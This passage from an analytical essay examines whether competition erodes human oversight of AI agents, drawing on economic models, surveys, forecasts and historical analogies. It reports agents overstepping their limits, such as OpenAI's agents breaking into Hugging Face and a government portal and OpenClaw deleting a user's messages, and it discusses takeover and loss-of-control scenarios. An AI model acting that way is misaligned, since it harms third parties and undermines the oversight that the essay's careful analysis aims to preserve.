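| Retailer waits | 73 | 18 |
| Retailer adopts now | 80 | 20 |

Each retailer does better by adopting now, whatever its rival does, so both adopt and each gets 20 instead of the 73 each would get if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the retailers agreed to wait, each would be tempted to break the agreement.

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed a race of this kind in 1985. Two firms can adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Each wants to adopt it just before the other, which pushes adoption earlier until being first is no better than being second. But if the advantage of moving first is small enough, the firms can both wait until a later date that suits them. Waiting is harder with more rivals. Steven Grenadier found in 2002 that competition erodes most of the value of waiting, so firms invest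 when they expect to do little better than break even. If outsiders also bear some of the losses, an investment that barely breaks even for the firm is bad for society.

Better information about the harm may not make companies more cautious. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that all know automation reduces workers' incomes and therefore demand for the firms' own products. They still automate more than they would if they decided together. The harm in this model is lost sales rather than accidents, but the incentive is similar because each firm keeps its own savings and shares the damage with everyone else.

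Caution can also hold for a long time and then collapse. In *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a model of people relying on AI for intellectual work, anyone whose output is below average incurs a penalty proportional to the shortfall. Suppose the penalty is 2 for each unit below average, and a company produces 90 if it reviews its agents' work and 100 if it doesn't. Suppose also that skipping review brings an expected accident loss of 15, which is an addition to the paper's model. If every company reviews, reviewing yields 90 and skipping yields 85, so no company gains by switching. But once more than a quarter of companies skip review, the average is high enough that those still reviewing net less than 85, and they do better to skip it too.

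Once all the companies have dropped review, each earns 85, less than before. The penalty no longer applies to any of them, because they are all at the average. A survey taken then would find no company that had lost business through caution, even though the fear of losing business led them to drop review.

### Does competition reward handing over control?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competitive pressure leads companies to give up caution. In a story he calls speculative, companies begin by checking their agents' work carefully. After months or years without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. Later they give agents open-ended goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose to their competitors.

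Hendrycks thinks a process like natural selection will also make the agents themselves more dangerous, even if nobody wants that. Agents differ, and companies copy the ones that do well, so those versions spread. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better.

The first part of the story is believable, since a quiet year is little evidence about the risk of rare disasters, and companies may relax anyway. Hendrycks's historical evidence is less direct. He points out that developers gave up programs with rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for neural networks that perform better but are harder to understand. This is little evidence of what their customers will allow, because a company can run a model it doesn't understand behind a gateway that checks every request.

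In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that as AI gets better and faster at decisions about investment and supply chains, companies with strict human oversight will fall behind those that cede control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Investors would also prefer companies that can copy an AI system over companies that must train people, and companies would stop training people for work they expect to automate. Caution would then be hard to restore, because a retailer that no longer trains accountants will eventually have nobody who can check an AI agent's accounts.

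Their argument depends on AI becoming better than people at these decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. METR's measurements of task horizons fit that assumption so far, but a longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean better judgment about a particular business.

A company might also keep people in charge because doing so is more profitable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model by the economist Susan Athey and others in which workers stop looking for useful information if an AI usually makes the decision. A company can lose more from this than it gains from the AI's better predictions. For example, a shop manager who expects to be overruled may not bother to find out that a wave of refund requests came from one spoiled delivery. In such cases, competition favours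 the company that leaves the decision to the manager, at least until the agent can get the same information itself.

### The case that careless companies lose

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason.

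One example is a hospital tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A hospital that learns of such a failure has good reason to test the next tool carefully.

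Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite driverless cars, where Waymo was careful and now leads, while Cruise and Uber's driverless unit were less careful and dropped out. They accept that companies will be constantly tempted to remove human checks, and that races to the bottom on safety have been common, for example in meatpacking, mining and steamboats. In their view, those races happened because companies could leave others to pay for accidents, and ended when regulation made the companies pay.

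AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Its first example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, but millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. The reply also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their hospitals.

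Grok is a fair counterexample to the claim that the market punishes carelessness. Doctors' use of ChatGPT is a weaker one, because a doctor who asks it to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. Doctors have adopted the tool quickly but given it little autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that people will be slow to let AI act alone, even if they are wrong about how quickly people start using it.

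The most aggressive users matter more for some kinds of harm than for others. If agents mostly make wrong refunds and break checkouts, total harm depends on what the majority of companies do, and a few reckless ones add little. If one company's agent can start a breach that spreads to thousands of others, caution at most other companies doesn't prevent it.

### How often accidents have to happen

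A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose companies that drop human review grow 3% a year faster than those that keep it, but an accident ruins some of them each year. If the yearly chance of ruin is 10%, only 35% of them are left after ten years, and their combined size relative to the careful companies has fallen by more than half. If the chance is 1%, about 90% survive, and their combined size has grown by about 22% relative to the careful companies. The two groups grow equally fast when the chance is about 2.9% a year.

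Under competition, companies therefore lose by having frequent accidents but can gain by risking rare ones, however severe. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this, noting that a very large company's eventual bankruptcy is little comfort if its failure brings down much of society.

Regulators can change the result by punishing companies before a disaster. If an authority withdraws a careless company's licence after a near miss, the company's yearly chance of ruin may rise from 1% to 5%, and carelessness is no longer an advantage. But someone has to connect the harm to the company, and Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example where this hasn't happened. TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms. Researchers still disagree about whether such feeds cause the harms people blame on them, so neither the market nor regulators did much to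 restrain the companies.

When an agent breaks a retailer's checkout, everyone can see who is at fault, as with a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that companies will be careful about this kind of harm without much prompting. Fault is harder to see when somebody uses a stolen password months later, as it is with harm from social media. For that kind of harm, Hendrycks's prediction looks better unless the law intervenes. Neither conclusion covers armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their argument.

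Slow adoption also doesn't prove that AI is safe. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat the speed of adoption and safety as separate questions. Their prediction about jobs relies on slow adoption, while their answer to misuse is resilience, meaning defences spread across society.

### Evidence that rivals change permissions

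There is little direct evidence that one company's adoption of AI agents leads another to loosen its agents' permissions. Most managers in the Vanson Bourne survey wanted AI projects authorised faster to stay competitive, but that doesn't show that anyone removed a check because of this pressure. The companies that told Illumio they now accept more cyber risk may have had reasons unrelated to rivals.

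Consultancies add to the pressure. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) told software executives that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents or risk "being outpaced by the competition". Gartner sells advice on such strategies. An executive who believed the warning would probably approve more spending and add agents to the company's products, but customers would still decide whether to let those agents act unsupervised.

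A better study would compare dated permission settings. Suppose that in March one supermarket lets an agent pay refunds without review, and in June a competitor raises its own agent's refund limit without any new test or safeguard. That would be good evidence of competitive pressure, especially if the competitor's internal messages mentioned the first supermarket. If the competitor had tested its agent in between, the test might explain the change instead. Companies rarely publish these settings, so researchers would need access to their records.

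### A developer's view of the race

Some of the best evidence comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by the head of Anthropic, a frontier developer. Amodei warns of a commercial "race to the bottom" and calls for slower progress in AI capabilities, both because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

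The plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. That fits the example of the two retailers, since letting in evaluators does little harm to a developer's competitive position, while slowing down could do a great deal unless the others slow down too.

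Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from such weak models. He is asking for a delay now because he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spend it on safety research.

In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also raise standards. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. By Amodei's own account, after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works only for practices that job applicants can see, but business customers could do the same, for example by telling a software vendor that they chose a competitor because its agent had better limits.

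The second essay also proposes a legal limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to bar a new frontier model from working on its successor for 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The wait restricts what a model is actually permitted to do, and the gap between the two periods suggests how much caution a developer feels able to exercise alone. The gap isn't proof, because Amodei describes the voluntary measures as first steps and Anthropic may lengthen its wait later. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a large concession for a company in a race.

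Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh, which suggests that investors didn't mind. One morning's price is weak evidence, though, and investors may have expected an industry-wide speed limit to protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026) raises a similar worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the first essay, but their responses did not commit them to anything.

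Slower progress would give a retailer's reviewers more time with each model, but the retailer could still give more freedom to the agents it already has. If Anthropic is right that there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they are given, autonomy could keep rising for some time even if no developer released anything new.

### Forecasts of adoption

Forecasts about agents cover quite different things, and most of them don't concern unreviewed action.

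| Forecast | What it measures | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents by the end of 2026 (Gartner) | Product features | Almost due, but hard to score |
| Over 40% of agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027 (Gartner) | Abandoned projects | Not yet due |
| At least 15% of day-to-day work decisions made autonomously by 2028 (Gartner) | Decisions by agents | Not yet due |
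| 4% of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | Use | Too low: 5.7% |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | Spending | Too low: $100 billion by July |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (Todd) | Capability | Too low: 94% by September |

Gartner made the first forecast in August 2025, when it put the share at less than 5%. Its announcement gives both "40%" and "up to 40%", and almost any result would satisfy the second version. Two months earlier, Gartner (2025) had predicted that 33% of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028. If both forecasts counted the same thing, Gartner made its date more than a year earlier and raised the number in two months. It probably used a looser definition in August, since it also gave a higher starting share.

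The definition of an agent matters because many vendors relabel older products as agents. Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents sold genuine ones. The forecast has probably come true if relabelled assistants count, but it may well fall short if an application needs an agent that can carry out a complex task from start to finish. Under either definition, an application counts even if the customer leaves its agent switched off or limits it to reading data, so the forecast could come true with very little autonomy.

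The forecast about cancelled projects runs for another year. In the Cequence survey, companies had indefinitely paused or discontinued 30% of their agent pilots, but pilots are easier to stop than full projects, and some paused ones may resume. Gartner partly blamed the technology, arguing in 2025 that models weren't mature enough to pursue complex business goals alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so for the forecast to come true, cost and weak controls would have to cause more of the cancellations. Cancelling projects also doesn't necessarily reduce autonomy, because many of them would never have reached production.

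Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the other forecasts in the table in October. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

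Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow. Models had already scored 40% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2025. METR measures the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a late 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

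Forecasters predicted AI's use and economic effects more accurately than its capabilities. They were off by years on mathematics, but the share of work tasks done with AI help, 5.7%, was less than 50% above their forecast. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd reports none. So the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it is wider than forecasters expected. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that inventing AI and adopting it happen at different speeds. It also means that companies could quickly give their agents more freedom if they stopped being cautious.

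### Forecasts of unreviewed action

Gartner's prediction about work decisions comes closest to forecasting autonomy. Gartner expects agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024, but doesn't define "decision" in its announcement. If choosing which email to answer first counts, agents could reach 15% without making any important decisions.

Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions in large enterprises, which leaves 31% unchecked. If "autonomously" means that nobody checks, agents would have to make about 48% of all day-to-day decisions at that rate for 15% to be autonomous. That seems unlikely by 2028, given that only 5.7% of work tasks involved any AI help at the end of 2025. Companies could reach the target sooner by checking less. If they verified only a quarter of agents' decisions, agents would need to make just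 20% of all decisions.

The forecast would be more useful if it separated decisions by how much harm they could do. In 2026, 26% of Illumio's respondents were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access permissions unsupervised. A forecaster could start from that figure and predict how many companies will actually allow this by the end of 2027, and Illumio or anyone else could check the prediction. A sharp rise without better safeguards would support Hendrycks and Kulveit, while a figure that stayed low as agents improved would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

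Companies' own plans are the closest thing to a forecast of when agents will act without review. If everyone in VentureBeat's August survey follows through, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents will let them make some production changes without review by August 2027. But the figure based on July's answers was 75%, and a 19-point drop in one month makes these plans a poor guide to the next year.

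## Agents that company caution does not reach

Companies' plans cover only the agents that companies choose to run. A retailer that refuses an agent doesn't reduce total dangerous autonomy if the same activity continues through agents the retailer doesn't control. Economists who study carbon taxes call this problem leakage, as when a factory closes in a country that has the tax and reopens in one that doesn't.

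Suppose a company's ban removes 100 units of unchecked action, each with an expected harm of 1. A share s comes back through agents the company can't see, and each returning unit is k times as harmful. The ban then cuts harm by

100 × (1 − s × k)

k is probably above 1, because a hidden agent leaves no log for the company and often has all of the employee's access. If 20% of the banned use comes back as hidden use and is three times as harmful, the ban cuts harm by 40% instead of 100%. If 40% comes back at the same k, the ban raises harm by 20%.

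### Agents that employees bring to work

Unsanctioned use means employees using AI tools their company has not approved, for example by running an agent on a work laptop or connecting a personal agent to a work email account.

AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* gives some idea of how widely staff use unsanctioned tools to build agents. The research firm Osterman surveyed 750 people responsible for data, security or AI at finance, healthcare and government organisations with at least 50 employees. Of these, 21.1% didn't know whether staff were building agents with unsanctioned tools. Respondents estimated that about a third of employees had access to such tools, up from about a quarter a year earlier. Access to approved tools also grew, so approving some tools doesn't seem to have replaced the unsanctioned ones.

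AvePoint sells software for governing AI, and its figures on access are rough. Managers have to guess at unsanctioned use they can't see, and "access" may mean only that the company doesn't block a website. In the same survey, 86% of organisations had delayed their agents over data concerns, by an average of nearly six months. Some employees may have brought their own agents because they were tired of waiting, but the survey doesn't test this.

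In early 2026 employees could bring a much more powerful tool to work. OpenClaw, first known as Clawdbot, is an open-source agent that can control its owner's computer and act without being asked. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm Snyk on engineers whose agents fixed tests and opened pull requests while they were away from their desks. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying OpenClaw when it began mass-deleting her messages, so expertise in AI safety evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

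Companies banned OpenClaw within weeks. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) lists Naver, Kakao and Danggeun among them. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) adds Meta and mentions a flaw that let outsiders bypass OpenClaw's login. Both entries are AI-written summaries of news reports.

None of these accounts measures whether employees obeyed, but the wording of two bans suggests how well each could work. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report about Jason Grad, who told the 20 employees of a technology startup to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer and connects it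 to work email breaks Grad's rule, but not the Meta executive's as Wired describes it. A company can also block unapproved software from connecting to its email and files, which protects them wherever the agent runs, whether or not employees obey.

Chinese officials restricted OpenClaw in some places and subsidized it in others. According to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, local governments in Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei offered up to 5 million yuan to businesses building OpenClaw applications, and engineers charged about $72 to install it on site. The industry ministry then barred it from banks, state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Adversa AI sells AI security and argues against bans, but its example shows how a ban may protect the banks' own systems without reducing the number of OpenClaw agents elsewhere.

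### Personal agents

Individuals can now buy similar abilities from large companies. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the US and Canada on 8 September 2026. By 21 October people had set up more than 10 million Muse agents, and a quarter of adopters used theirs daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. More than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week within weeks of the launch, according to internal data cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Setting up an agent doesn't mean relying on it, but probably few companies have given so many people access to one so quickly.

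OpenAI's Dots, which also launched in September, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. At first, only subscribers paying $100 a month could use them. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan and, for the first time, to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The main restraint had been the cost of computing. OpenAI says that one of its newer models costs about a seventh as much as the original on harder everyday tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that a limited release would help the company learn how people use Dots. That is a cautious reason, but the limited release lasted only about two months.

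Approval prompts also limit personal agents. Purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature need the user's consent. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought TV and requests a refund once its owner approves. People probably read a request to spend $200 of their own money more carefully than the day's hundredth request to approve a coding command.

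Meta has a financial reason to minimize such interruptions, because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. In the first week, Meta also had the payment company Stripe raise its credit limits because people were buying more than either company expected, not because of any evidence that the agent had become safer.

Most of the harm from shopping agents will probably be ordinary. If 2.5 million daily users each let Muse make one $200 purchase a month, and one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong, that makes 2,500 bad purchases a month, worth $500,000 in total. Shops would refund many of them, and a single serious outage at a retailer could cost more.

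Access to accounts is a bigger worry. Ortiz reports that Dots can now sign in to websites using stored passwords. If an employee's password manager includes work accounts, the agent could sign in to the company's systems and be hard to tell apart from the employee, and blocking unapproved software connections might not stop it. A weakness in a popular agent could also expose millions of people's accounts at once.

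### Small and new firms

Small firms are hard to study because most surveys leave them out. AvePoint's survey covered only organisations with at least 50 employees, and Cequence's only those with at least 1,000. In Census Bureau data, which include small businesses, they appear less likely than large ones to use AI. But a small firm that adopts an agent often has no security department to review it.

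Grad's startup has only 20 employees, so Grad could issue a ban in one late-night message, without a committee or a queue. Grad could also lift it just as quickly. At other small firms, the founder wants the agent. Snyk found OpenClaw users who were running entire companies through it. OpenAI promotes Dots to people starting a side business. The agent can build them a website and then keep looking for customers.

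An agent at a small firm can usually lose less money and leak fewer records than one at a large firm. The danger grows if the small firm holds passwords to larger companies' systems or writes software that thousands of others use. A bank may examine its own agents for months while relying on a ten-person supplier that examines none. The bank can require limits on suppliers' agents in its contracts, but only for suppliers it knows about and can check.

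New firms may have no human checks to remove, because they can design their work around agents from the start. Liability won't discourage them much, since a firm with few assets can't pay for a disaster. If such a firm grows quickly, the permissions it gives agents may become normal in its industry before any established company relaxes its rules.

### Developers' own agents

A frontier developer can use a model before customers can decide whether to adopt it. Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview on research work in April 2026, before its release. According to Tom's Hardware, the model made training code run about 52 times faster, compared with about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make such code four times faster. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their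 output, though The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller.

Agents now do much of Anthropic's software work. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Neely (2026), in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*, cites the company's engineers as saying that merged code changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes per change, reviewing 30,000 would take more than 300 people a full workday. Automated checks presumably do much of this review, and Wilmers and colleagues found that employees increasingly build tools to monitor their agents.

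Anthropic also runs very large teams of agents. In September it published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents running on an internal research model. It then reproduced the work with 1,000 agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The project had several layers of safety controls, but Anthropic alone decided whether they were good enough.

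These figures don't measure how much the agents do unchecked, since someone may have chosen the goal of each code change and approved the result. METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR attributes much of the acceleration to AI. But according to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI mainly helps researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

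AI developers mostly write the rules for their own internal agents. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Outside evaluators add limited scrutiny. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if speed is a danger, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning.

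METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was the report's reliance on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR takes no payment for its work, though developers give it free access to their models.

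Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a developer divides its computing power. When cautious customers use less computing power, more is available for the developer's own agents, and the third measurement could reveal this shift. But weak sales would also leave the developer with less money to buy computing power, so customers' caution could either increase or reduce the amount available to those agents.

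### Which agents could cause severe harm

Criminals and hostile states have no reason to wait for a security review. They can download an open-source agent such as OpenClaw and remove its limits, and no vendor can then switch it off. Money, skill, law enforcement and their targets' defences are what limit them. Company caution helps if it leaves attackers fewer powerful agents to hijack, but it could hurt if it keeps companies from using agents for defence. Respondents to AvePoint's survey rated responding to new cyber threats as the most important use for agents, ahead of customer service and coding.

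Among organisations that mean no harm, developers' internal use of agents probably matters most for severe harm and least for ordinary business harm. The invented figures below compare 10,000 ordinary companies with five frontier developers.

| | Outage costing $1 million | Disaster costing $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance at each company | 2% | 1 in 10 million |
| Yearly chance at each developer | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
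| Expected harm from all companies | $200 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm from all developers | $100,000 | $50 million |

If caution halves the risk at every ordinary company, expected harm from outages falls by almost half, but expected harm from disasters falls by only about 8%, from $60 million to $55 million.

With these numbers of organisations, developers add more to the total risk of disaster than all the companies together only if a disaster is over 2,000 times as likely at each developer as at each company. Nobody has measured this ratio, but there are reasons to think it is large. Developers get the most capable models first, and they have enormous computing power and the code that trains the next model. An agent that damages that code could introduce a fault into a model that thousands of companies later use. OpenAI's internal agents have already broken into Hugging Face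 and an Australian government portal, neither of which had chosen to use those agents.

### What large customers change for everyone else

Cautious companies could still reduce risk elsewhere if their demands improve products that others also use. A bank might refuse to buy an agent without an audit log, administrator controls and careful defaults. Once the vendor has built these for the bank, it can offer them to a two-person firm at little extra cost.

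How much this helps depends on the feature. Logs do little for customers who never read them, and administrator controls protect only customers with an administrator. Defaults and built-in limits protect more people because they work even for those who have never thought about them. AWS's agent, for example, does not delete resources even when a customer's policy allows it, which protects careless customers too.

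In the clearest documented case of a customer changing an agent, Replit separated databases after Jason Lemkin complained, which could protect other customers too. But Lemkin was one user with a large audience, not a cautious corporate buyer, and he complained after the damage was done. AWS's Greenlight, which is aimed at wary enterprises, fits the argument better, but AWS had other reasons to build it.

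Retailers may gain some influence over personal agents. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for secure dealings between consumers' agents and businesses' agents. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects uneven adoption among businesses that don't want to give up their customer relationships, and thinks more will join once agents have shown they can operate safely. If large retailers required proof that a person had approved each purchase, every Muse user who shopped with them would get that protection. But the retailers' main concern may be keeping their customers, and a standard that solves that problem needn't make agents any safer.

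OpenAI turned Dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, so a company that doesn't want them has to turn them off. This suggests that having large customers doesn't ensure careful defaults. OpenAI also refined Dots with its $100-a-month subscribers, whom it describes as "really eager early adopters", so enthusiasts helped shape an agent that cautious companies received later. Companies can also want more autonomy themselves. Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission prompts.

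Many companies address the problem themselves instead of pressing vendors to fix it. Third-party tools that monitor agents' actions were the top planned investment in AvePoint's survey. AvePoint sells such tools and benefits from this finding, but buying them also makes sense for a company that can't wait for a vendor to redesign a product. The tools protect the companies that buy them but don't change the agent for other customers.

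Better products also don't reach every agent. Anyone can copy and change OpenClaw's code, so a bank can't make OpenClaw users keep a safer default by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Staff at a frontier developer may use a model internally without the controls the company later sells with it. Training the model to be harder to trick should help there too, if it happens before internal use begins.

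A large customer could go further and make its contract depend on how the developer oversees its own agents. A bank, for example, could ask for one of the measures Anthropic has proposed, such as the share of internal agents' actions that a person or an automated system checks. The bank would need an outside evaluator to confirm the answer and would have to be willing to buy from another developer if the answer was bad.

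## Cloud computing, lifts, automated trading and driverless cars

Companies have used AI agents for only a few years, so it is too early to tell whether their caution will last. Cloud computing, driverless lifts, automated trading and driverless cars have longer histories, and all four spread even though people feared them.

| | What people feared | Who could refuse | What ended the refusal | Which controls remained |
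|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Breaches, outages, being tied to one provider | Each customer, and government reviewers | Lower costs, certificates, the example of early adopters | Certification and bank supervision |
| Driverless lifts | Riding without an operator | Passengers and building owners | A costly strike, long after the lifts had safer doors | Door bumpers, automatic stopping, a telephone |
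| Automated trading | Faulty orders flooding the market | Brokers and their regulator | There was little refusal to end | Automatic limits on orders |
| Driverless cars | Crashes | Passengers, and states that require permits | Permits and a gradual opening to the public | Permits that a state can suspend |

The table includes only technologies that succeeded, so it can't show how often companies reject a technology permanently. The four cases are better evidence of what happens to safety controls after people stop refusing.

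### Cloud computing

Cloud customers rent computing power, storage or software over the internet instead of running their own servers. In 2008 the research firm IDC asked 244 IT executives and their business colleagues what worried them about the cloud. Security came first "by far", according to IDC's *IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2* (2008). Nearly 75% considered it a serious concern, SupplyChainBrain reports. Respondents also worried about outages, with some reason, since AWS had gone down for two hours that February and taken customers such as the New York Times down with it.

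IDC repeated the survey in 2009, and security was again the top concern (Gens, *New IDC IT Cloud Services Survey*, 2009). This time 87% of respondents cited it (Network Computing, *IDC Survey*, 2010). The rise may only reflect a change in how IDC counted. The 2009 figures include everyone who rated a concern at least 3 out of 5 (slides by Gens, *Bringing Cloud Into the Enterprise*), while IDC seems to have counted only ratings of 4 and 5 in 2008.

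Other surveys found the same reluctance. ITIC's *Corporations Prefer Terra Firma to the Cloud* reports that 85% of companies did not plan to adopt any kind of cloud between June 2009 and June 2010, and that 83% would want specific security guarantees first. Computerwoche's *Survey casts doubt on cloud adoption* quotes an analyst who said companies were "very risk-averse and that won't change". An IT manager in the same article thought trusting email or financial transactions to the cloud was asking for trouble.

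Companies changed their minds, but it took years. The share of EU enterprises paying for cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. Of those paying in 2025, 85.2% used the cloud for email and 58.2% for finance or accounting software, roughly what the IT manager wouldn't hand over. Nearly two thirds used it for security software. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 85% of large businesses bought cloud services.

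Fear of security breaches only partly explains why companies waited to adopt cloud computing. In 2014, it was the main reason companies already using the cloud didn't use it more. But the 81% of companies that didn't use the cloud mostly said they knew too little about it, according to a release by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Saran (2014) reports that large companies mentioned the risk of a breach more often than small and medium-sized ones (57% to 38%), yet were twice as likely to use the public cloud. Companies' stated fears were therefore a poor predictor of whether they would use the cloud, and the same may be true of AI agents.

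### Certificates and what they left out

Buyers who wanted guarantees could increasingly rely on certificates. In 2011 the US government told its agencies to use cloud services wherever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. It also set up FedRAMP, a programme that reviews a service once so that other agencies don't have to repeat the work. In one common process, the provider pays an outside firm to assess the service, an agency that wants to use it also reviews it, and FedRAMP's staff make the final decision.

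MeriTalk reports that FedRAMP has now authorised more than 500 services. But *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found nine agencies using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised.

The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica describes a refusal that only delayed approval. In 2020 FedRAMP began reviewing GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions they still didn't have the diagrams, and in October 2023 FedRAMP ended the review. It restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024.

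FedRAMP approved Microsoft's cloud service mainly because agencies already depended on it. The rules let them use it during the review, and the Justice Department had done so since 2020. FedRAMP warned of unknown risks and set conditions for continued oversight. Microsoft says that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams.

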